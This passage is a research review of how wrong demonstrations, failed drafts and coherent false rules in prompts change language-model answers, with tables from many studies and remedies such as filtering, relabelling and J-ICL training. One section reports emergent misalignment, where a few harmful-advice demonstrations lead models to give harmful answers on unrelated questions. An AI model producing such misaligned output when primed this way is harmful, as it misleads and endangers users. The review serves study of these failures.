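The model evidently copied the irrelevance of example solutions but not their bad logic. When the example solutions used invalid reasoning, the model's correct answers still almost always came from sound reasoning. When the example solutions were about problems other than the ones posed, 15 of the 20 model solutions that the researchers read were irrelevant to the question, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs.

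Results on individual problems also changed more than the small average loss from invalid steps suggests. On 196 of the 800 problems, the model was right with only one of the two kinds of examples, and on 62 of those it was right only with the invalid ones. The test doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless, because the invalid chocolate example still ends with the right answer, 39, while the versions with other numbers end with 21.

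### Do newer models still use worked examples?

Wang, Min and colleagues found that none of their changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which had already been trained on step-by-step solutions. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused their invalid examples on GSM8K and found that the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed. Examples of step-by-step reasoning are less useful to a model that already solves such problems that way.

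By 2025, even correct examples had stopped helping many models. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights generally solved maths problems as well or better without examples. Much of the apparent benefit of examples had come from a flaw in scoring. Common test software took the last number as the answer, so it could miss the answers of models without examples, which wrote them inside a box as instructed. After the researchers corrected the scoring, the benefit disappeared for the stronger models, but examples still helped older, weaker models such as Llama-2-7B.

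Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" also did little harm in most settings, especially to the largest model. Cheng, Pan and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. But a string of X's contains no false information, so the test can't show whether the models would also ignore a plausible mistake.

Some evidence also suggests that examples still affect capable models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Mathstral-7B, a maths model from 2024, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones. When the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, it solved 81.6% to 83.6%. The human examples therefore probably lowered its accuracy by moving it away from its usual way of solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, improved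 from 67.3% to about 80% with human examples, but adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples worked just as well.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, can do worse still with examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models problems similar to the test question, with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

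The researchers give two reasons: models copy steps from problems that only look similar, and they fail to transfer the useful strategy. In one case, the example ruled out pairs of neighbours, but the new problem ruled out only three occupied chairs in a row. The model still ruled out all pairs of neighbours. Another case, about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, is less convincing. The researchers treat it as an error to conclude that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. That step is correct, because the digits total 36 and no other split satisfies the test for divisibility by 11.

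Removing the example before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the lost accuracy. A longer procedure worked better, in which the model compared the example problem with the new one, noted which techniques carried over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 12 points over answering directly, so the examples contained something useful.

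None of these studies gave reasoning models faulty solutions to other problems. The closest evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3 models lost accuracy after a single wrong example even in thinking mode, but those examples contained only answers.

### Failed attempts at the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put a failed attempt at the test problem itself into the prompt and asked the model to check it and then solve the problem. Unlike a demonstration, which solves a different problem, such an attempt proposes an answer to the question the model has to solve, so the model can copy its steps or its answer without inferring any rule. The results therefore apply mainly to systems that ask a model to improve an earlier draft, and they don't show that wrong solutions to other problems would do similar harm.

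The study tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of general and scientific questions, a code task and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. For each task, the three best open-weight models wrote the drafts. To exclude problems that were too easy or too hard, the researchers kept only those on which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They removed the hidden reasoning from the drafts, leaving only the written solutions. The prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then give a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model made 16 attempts per problem.

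The table gives average accuracy on four of the eight tasks, without a draft and with one wrong draft. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran the first three models only on competition maths because of the cost.

| Model | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 → 88.1 | 91.1 → 84.8 | – | – |
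| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 → 98.8 | 99.4 → 99.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 → 95.0 | 99.4 → 100.0 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 → 43.8 | 61.0 → 48.5 | 58.2 → 35.7 | 77.3 → 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 17.5 | 58.6 → 20.5 | 47.0 → 16.9 | 78.3 → 41.6 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 → 67.5 | 80.4 → 65.5 | 66.8 → 49.4 | 79.5 → 56.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 → 53.1 | 63.1 → 54.2 | 51.6 → 35.3 | 75.4 → 46.0 |
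| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 → 41.3 | 49.7 → 36.9 | 57.6 → 34.2 | 78.5 → 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 → 30.6 | 42.3 → 34.2 | 47.8 → 27.1 | 76.3 → 32.9 |
| Llama-8B, R1-distilled | 21.3 → 8.1 | 10.4 → 7.4 | 31.5 → 20.7 | 35.3 → 5.4 |
| Qwen-7B, R1-distilled | 33.1 → 11.9 | 19.6 → 10.1 | 21.3 → 14.7 | 40.7 → 15.6 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost the most accuracy, an average of 32 points over all eight tasks. A second wrong draft usually lowered accuracy further, except in competition maths. Given two wrong drafts, seven of the eight open-weight models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam. They had scored 37% to 71% without drafts, so they were probably adopting the drafts' wrong answers.

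The three proprietary models lost only about 2 to 3 points on average over the four maths sets. The problems were hard for the open-weight models, but the Gemini models solved nearly all of them unaided, so the test was easier for the proprietary models. The two Gemini models have identical scores in 6 of 12 conditions, including all three conditions on AIME 2025, which may be a copying error in the paper.

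In the study, wrong drafts lowered GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 on AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, from 83.1% to 40.0%. This result covers only 10 of the 30 problems. Single-attempt accuracy on those ten fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other 20, single-attempt accuracy over the whole competition would fall by about 11 points. The results on GPQA, with 132 problems, and the Game of 24, with 653, are firmer evidence.

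Correct drafts help, so the value of drafts depends on how often they are right. GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.1% of attempts at the ten AIME problems after a correct draft and 17.5% after a wrong one. If its own first drafts were right 51.9% of the time and had the same effects, a second round would lower its accuracy from 51.9% to about 0.519 × 73.1 + 0.481 × 17.5 = 46%. Consistent with this estimate, accuracy gradually declined when the researchers had the model repeatedly revise its own answer. It rose steadily when they took a majority vote among independent attempts.

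### How closely the new errors resemble the old

The researchers used the Game of 24 to measure whether models follow the structure of a wrong draft. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where they join. Tree edit distance measures how much two solutions differ by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other.

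Suppose the numbers are 8, 4, 7 and 1, and the draft is (8 − 4) × (7 + 1) = 32. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) = 24, so the distance between the two is 1. Models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. This remained true when the researchers no longer gave them permission to reuse ideas from the draft.

As the example shows, a correct solution can also be close to a wrong draft. The distance shows that the draft influenced the structure of the new solution, but only the loss of accuracy shows that the influence did harm.

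### Warnings and other remedies

A model might repeat an error in a draft only because it fails to detect it. To test this, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues stated several times in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect. The six models tested still usually did worse than without a draft, but the warning helped more than the paper's summary suggests. On GPQA, both Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B came within 3 points of their accuracy without a draft. In the Game of 24, the warning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 41.6% to 74.4%. But on AIME 2024, it did not help GPT-OSS-20B, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy further, to 25.0%.

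On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft and a warning than with no draft. The researchers suggest this is because the exam depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. Another likely reason is that the warning rules out one of the four options.

The researchers also looked only at attempts in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. Easier problems are probably overrepresented among these attempts, yet GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, far below its 51.9% without a draft. Nemotron-7B scored 76.0%, above its usual 67.5%. Recognising that a draft is wrong is therefore enough to prevent a loss of accuracy in some models but not in others.

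Two remedies clean up the draft before the model uses it. The model can rewrite the draft, or it can filter it by planning an approach without seeing the draft, then keeping only the draft's steps that seem correct and fit the plan. Filtering worked better overall. On GPQA, it brought all six models to within about 3 points of their accuracy without a draft, or above it. It worked less well on the code task, where Qwen3-32B reached 62.9%, compared with 75.8% without a draft. Both methods at least double the computation, which a user could instead use for independent attempts.

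The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with incorrect ones. The examples demonstrated reusing a correct draft and starting again after finding an error. Accuracy after an incorrect draft rose by 23 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three maths sets. After a correct draft, it fell by 22 to 28 points on all four, so the training would lower overall accuracy if correct and incorrect drafts were equally common. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy after incorrect drafts by 2 to 5 points.

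### Bad advice that affects unrelated answers

The experiments so far measured whether wrong examples affect answers to the same kind of question. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also affect answers to other kinds of question. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues produced the same effect with examples in the prompt.

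The tested models came from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. After 16 examples from one narrow area, 1% to 24% of their answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the area. Two examples were sometimes enough to cause misaligned answers. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

A model can't use a rule for giving financial advice to answer a question about philosophy. It may instead infer what kind of author wrote the examples and answer as that author would, much as Llama did in Bigelow and colleagues' tests with personality questions. Afonin and colleagues describe the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the effect, and telling them to put the context first increased it.

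How a prompt presents bad answers can matter as much as their content. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 varied questions. The rate of misaligned responses was below 1% when the harmful answers appeared as documents to consult, and 30 to 32 points higher when they appeared as demonstrations. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to either subject. Demonstrations of false beliefs, with no harmful advice, also produced a gap of 16 points.

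The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as negative examples, so the layout alone was not enough to cause misaligned answers. When the researchers asked Gemini to continue the style of the documents, its share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. Gemini therefore seems to respond to whether the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points with financial advice, and several other current models showed none.

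## Coherent false rules and training models to resist them

Li and colleagues tested prompts in which every demonstration follows the same false rule about the real world. These demonstrations agree with one another, whereas careless labeling errors usually conflict with the correct labels around them. The researchers' benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions, five for each of 700 false theories, in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. They took 200 of the theories from internet pseudoscience and invented the other 500 in the same style. Each question has a textbook answer and a different answer that follows from the false theory.

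### A false law of motion

In the paper's sample question, the user presents a home-made law of mechanics. It says that every moving object has a "motion force", which the user equates with its actual average net force:

F = M × V_f / t

Here M is the object's mass, V_f its final velocity and t the time taken. The real law uses the change in velocity, F = M × (V_f − V_i) / t, where V_i is the initial velocity. The user believes the law applies to real objects and gives three solved examples. The last column, with the true force, is not in the prompt:

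| Mass | Velocity | Time | Answer in the prompt | True force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 | 2 |
| 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 | 4 |
| 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 | 17.5 |

The user then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The user's law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, and the real law gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons.

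A program sorts each response into one of three categories: "Reality" if it gives the textbook answer (8), "Context" if it gives the false rule's answer (24), and "Other" if it gives neither. The main score leaves out the third category:

Reality Rate = Reality / (Reality + Context)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the textbook answer to 49.57% of the questions and the false rule's answer to 40.43%, so its Reality Rate is 49.57 / 90.00 = 55.08%.

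### Results for recent models

| Model | Reality | Context | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

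Only GPT-5.6 Sol chose the textbook answer more often than the false one. The table isn't a full ranking of the strongest models of September 2026, because it includes no model from Anthropic and Google's only entry is from its faster, cheaper Flash line. It also doesn't show how many of these questions each model could answer correctly without the false theory.

*MisleadQA* (2026) deals with that last problem by counting only questions that a model answers correctly without any added text. It uses passages instead of demonstrations. A false passage led six models to the wrong answer on 75% of those questions. A true passage that didn't apply to the question did so on an average of 29%, but one older model, OLMo-2-13B, raised that average, and the other five ranged from 16% to 26%.

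### Model size and the source of the error

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. They compared the Reality Rate with accuracy on ICLEval, a set of 2,040 ordinary in-context learning problems. From the model with 0.6 billion weights to the one with 14 billion, ICLEval accuracy rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. They call this an inverse-scaling trend, meaning that larger models do worse.

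The evidence for a trend is weak. The Reality Rate was 27.66% at 4 billion weights and 27.51% at 8 billion, so almost the whole decline comes from the largest model. A safer conclusion is that resistance to false rules did not improve as the models became much better at learning from examples. Five of the six models in the table above scored higher than any of these Qwen3 models, but they differ in training as well as size.

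The researchers then removed parts of the prompt. Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.83 points, removing only the user's statement of the theory raised it by 7.53, and removing both raised it by 43.82. The demonstrations therefore had far more influence than the user's statement of the theory.

Even with both removed, the Reality Rate was probably only about 70%, since the reported rates with the full prompt are all between 24% and 28%. The models must sometimes have reached the false answer on their own, which is plausible because forgetting to subtract the initial velocity is an easy mistake. Some of the "Context" answers with the full prompt may also be ordinary errors of this kind.

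The researchers looked for a cause in Qwen3-4B by searching its late feed-forward blocks for neurons (single values within a block) that became more active with the demonstrations and favoured the false answer. They then set 50 of these neurons to the values they had in a prompt without demonstrations. On 209 theories not used in the search, this raised the true answer's score relative to the false answer's by 0.069 on average, while replacing random neurons had almost no effect. A shift of that size would raise the true answer's probability from 25% to about 26% if the false answer had the other 75%. Replacing 20 neurons gave a shift of 0.047 with a standard error of 0.035, which could easily be chance. These neurons explain very little of the error, far less than the share of the harm from flipped labels that the five attention heads explained in GPT-J.

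### Is following the rule always a mistake?

The answer 24 newtons is wrong as physics, but it is less clearly a bad response to the sample prompt. The words "real object" and "actual" favour 8 newtons. However, the user also defines "actual average net force" as the motion force, works through three cases with that definition, and ends the prompt at "Answer:". A reader could reasonably take this as a request to apply the law once more. The researchers deliberately left out any statement that the law is false or that the model should ignore it.

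For a base model, 24 may be the better prediction, because the model continues text, and an author who believes in the law and wrote the first three answers would probably write 24 next. This weakens the Qwen3 results as evidence of a failure of judgement.

A chat assistant should usually answer 8 and point out the error in the law, because the user seems to want a fact about the world and has a false belief about it. But an assistant that misses the error gets the same score as one that notices it and assumes the user wants the law applied anyway.

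Other benchmarks reward models for following the prompt. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from the text they are given. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the subjects of its 1,899 tasks include invented game rules and fictional legal systems. One part of *FaithEval* gives models passages that contradict known facts and rewards answers that stay faithful to the passage. A model that always followed the prompt would do well on that part and score zero on FakeContext-Bench. Neither score alone shows whether a model can tell when to follow the prompt and when to resist it.

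Small changes in wording can signal which situation applies. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of it. GPT-5.5 gave that wrong answer 95.6% of the time after "Instruction:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% after "Example:". The other three models showed the same pattern. Models' answers can therefore depend heavily on the status a prompt gives its contents, which FakeContext-Bench leaves vague. The result doesn't show that models ignore solved examples, because the added text was a single claim about the test question.

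The scoring program adds a smaller problem. If a response contains both the textbook answer and the false rule's answer, the program looks at the last sentence with a word such as "therefore", or at the last three sentences if there is none, and normally counts whichever answer comes later. These rules would count "The actual net force is 8 N. Your formula would give 24 N" as following the false rule. Li and colleagues compared the program with human judgement on 100 responses that contained both answers. The program agreed on all 43 that people judged to follow the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 that people judged to give the textbook answer. Its errors therefore tend to overstate how often models follow the false rule. The size of the effect depends on how often a model mentions both answers, which probably varies between models.

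### How J-ICL works

The researchers' remedy is a training method called Jurisdiction In-Context Learning, or J-ICL. It is meant to teach a model to learn rules from demonstrations and also to judge whether those rules apply to the question. The paper illustrates it with counting letters:

1. Start with a prompt whose demonstrations follow the right rule. The question is how often "a" occurs in "a man is sitting in a chair with girl dolls all around him", and the answer is 6. The researchers call this a J+ episode.
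2. Change the answers in all the demonstrations by one false rule, such as adding one, so that 4, 4 and 1 become 5, 5 and 2. Add a statement that this is a private proposal and that ordinary counting still applies. The result is a J− episode. The false rule gives 7, but the training answer is still 6.
3. Make more J− episodes for the same question by changing the false rule, the wording of the statement, or the order or number of the demonstrations.
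4. Train the model on ordinary J+ episodes, on pairs of one J+ and one J− episode, and on pairs of J− episodes.

The training data contained 16,875 such questions from 102 kinds of task, with 33,419 J− episodes. When the answer is a list, the false rule might reverse its order or shift each item by one place.

The training loss counts only the tokens of the final answer:

loss = −Σ log P(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

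Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9 in the J+ episode and 0.2 in the J− episode. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, and the loss for the pair is their average, 0.86. Training can lower this mostly by making the model more confident in "6" when the demonstrations suggest 7. The total loss combines the three kinds of training material:

total = (1 − a − b) × ordinary J+ loss + a × J+/J− pair loss + b × J−/J− pair loss

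For Qwen3-8B, the three weights began at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and the first fell slightly as training went on.

Both halves of a J+/J− pair have the same right answer, so a model could get both right by ignoring the demonstrations and counting the letters. The ordinary episodes are essential because only tasks where the model has to work out the rule from the demonstrations discourage that shortcut.

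### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues compared J-ICL with two earlier methods that train models to learn from demonstrations: MetaICL, which keeps the ordinary labels, and symbol tuning, which replaces them with arbitrary ones. These are the shares of all FakeContext-Bench questions that each model answered with the textbook answer:

| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
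|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.60% | 20.26% | 21.89% | 22.89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.06% | 21.31% | 8.11% | 28.86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.29% | 19.51% | 6.89% | 32.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.66% | 3.14% | 17.54% | 33.40% |

J-ICL raised this share by 9.20 points on average and ICLEval accuracy by 5.84. The earlier methods, symbol tuning and MetaICL, sometimes made models more likely to follow false rules. The largest loss was 14.95 points, for Qwen3-8B after symbol tuning, but symbol tuning hardly affected two of the models and MetaICL hardly affected three.

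The effect of J-ICL also differed widely between models, which the average doesn't show. After the training, Qwen3-4B gave slightly more textbook answers, but it also gave the false rule's answer more often, and fewer of its responses matched neither. Its Reality Rate went from 27.66% to 27.43%, so it got no better at choosing between the two answers. The Reality Rate rose by 6 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, 13 in Qwen3-14B and 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. All four models still gave the false rule's answer more often than the textbook one.

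In Qwen3-8B, most of the benefit came from including J− episodes. Training without them lowered its Reality Rate from 27.51% to 17.25%, while training with them raised it to 33.95%. Training on the same episodes without keeping the pairs together gave 32.66%, so pairing added only about a point, though it raised ICLEval accuracy by four points.

The sample J− episodes are clearer than the benchmark's questions. One includes an instruction to use ordinary letter counting, and the other includes an instruction to give the result of the program still in use. A model could get both right by following these instructions instead of the demonstrations. The sample question about motion force contains no such instruction, which may help explain why the improvement was limited.

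J-ICL might also have taught models to give the standard answer whenever they see words like "private". The researchers tested this by describing the same rule as either private or official, stating in both versions that it applied to the question. Qwen3-8B trained with J-ICL gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, so the wording rarely changed its answer. The gains from J-ICL were still 3 to 7 points when the researchers reworded the statements in FakeContext-Bench.

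Stronger training made models more resistant to false rules but worse at ordinary learning from examples. In Qwen3-4B, doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) raised the Reality Rate from 27.43% to 38.75%, but ICLEval accuracy fell from 73.14% to 65.29%, slightly below its level before training. Increasing the share of J− material from 40% to 60% had a similar effect. The chosen settings were those that best preserved ordinary learning from examples.

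### Marking examples as wrong

A simpler idea is to leave wrong answers in the prompt but mark them as wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tried this on 17 classification datasets and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They first had the model label eight examples. A second prompt then showed each example with the model's label and the correct one, followed by the test text and the model's initial label for it. The model had to give the correct label for the test text.

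This did worse than ordinary demonstrations, significantly so once a quarter of the examples contained a correction, and the loss grew with the number of corrections. The researchers conclude that the corrections confuse the models. The results on SST-2 film reviews suggest something more orderly. These are the macro-F1 scores when all eight examples contained a correction, with the last column showing roughly what a model would score if it always reversed its first prediction:

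| Model | Ordinary demonstrations | With corrections | 100 minus the ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.9 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-J | 71.7 | 21.0 | 28.3 |

A model guessing at random would score near 50 on this balanced task with two labels. The first three models instead almost always changed their first answer, which was usually right. They were continuing the pattern in the prompt, where every example showed a prediction followed by a different label. Those labels were correct, but together the examples implied that the model's predictions are always wrong.

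When only two of the eight examples contained a correction, Llama scored 90.7 on the film reviews, compared with 91.2 when given ordinary demonstrations. Corrections therefore do little harm when they are about as rare as real errors, but they did not help Llama here.

Marked errors were more useful in mathematics. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight problems, each with a wrong solution marked "Incorrect" and a right one marked "Correct". In one problem, the task is to find the total calories in a box of 4 bags, where each bag holds 20 cookies and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution divides the 400 calories in a bag by 4 to get 100, and the right one gets 1,600.

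Prompts with marked errors beat ordinary worked examples in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average gain was 1.6 points on solving new problems and 4.4 points on correcting a wrong solution. Adding explanations of the errors usually made the results worse. The prompts with marked errors also beat prompts with 14 correct examples in over 80% of cases, so prompt length doesn't explain the gain.

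The classification prompt supplies a first prediction that the model can reverse, but a new maths problem doesn't, so the model can't solve it by copying the change from "Incorrect" to "Correct". The wrong solutions may instead draw the model's attention to a step that needs care. The maths prompts always included the right solution, so the results don't show that a warning would make an uncorrected error harmless.

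### Relabelling and filtering

If the wrong labels aren't known in advance, someone has to find them first. Calibration and the channel method can make a model less sensitive to labels, but they don't identify the wrong ones. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared several ways to do so, using a small classifier or language model trained on a clean tenth of the data. The table shows accuracy for GPT-Neo-2.7B with ten retrieved examples, first with no wrong labels in the collection and then with half of them wrong:

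| Method | MRPC (paraphrases) | SST-5 (five-way film reviews) | Tweets (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70.3% → 52.5% | 35.6% → 26.4% | 65.7% → 50.3% |
| Dropping suspect examples | 44.6% → 32.8% | 34.3% → 32.9% | 61.5% → 57.7% |
| Relabelling all ten together | 71.1% → 67.4% | 36.6% → 36.2% | 64.2% → 64.0% |

Relabelling prevented most of the loss. Dropping suspect examples helped on two datasets when half the labels were wrong, but on MRPC it did more harm than the wrong labels did. Kang and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable classifier. Relabelling all ten examples at once worked better than relabelling them in smaller groups, apparently because the examples give useful information about one another.

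The comparison omits the option of retrieving examples only from the clean tenth of the MRPC training set, which might work as well as repairing the others. That tenth contains about 370 correctly labelled examples, more than enough to fill a prompt with ten.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, developed a method that needs no clean set. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

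perplexity = exp(−average log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Wrong answers tend to raise perplexity, but so do hard questions, so the method compares each example with the most similar ones in the collection. If the example's perplexity is in the higher half of that group, the method replaces the example with the nearest one from the lower half.

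On SCIQ, a set of science questions, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.31% to 48.06% when 60% of the answers in the collection were replaced with irrelevant ones. Irrelevant answers, such as "Earth" for the smallest unit of an organ, should be easier to detect than plausible mistakes. Without the method, prompts with eight examples from a noisy collection generally did worse than prompts with two.

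Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, estimate how much each labelled example would raise or lower a small model's error if that model trained on it. After flipping 20% of the labels in four datasets, they chose demonstrations by combining this estimate with similarity to the question, which gave higher accuracy than using similarity alone.

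None of these methods is designed for a collection where every example follows the same false rule. Gao and colleagues assume that most answers are correct, so their method can replace a suspect example with a better neighbour. If all the examples about force use the motion-force law, every replacement has the same error. A relabelling model trained on textbook physics could correct the examples, but it would also overwrite a rule that the user had changed on purpose.
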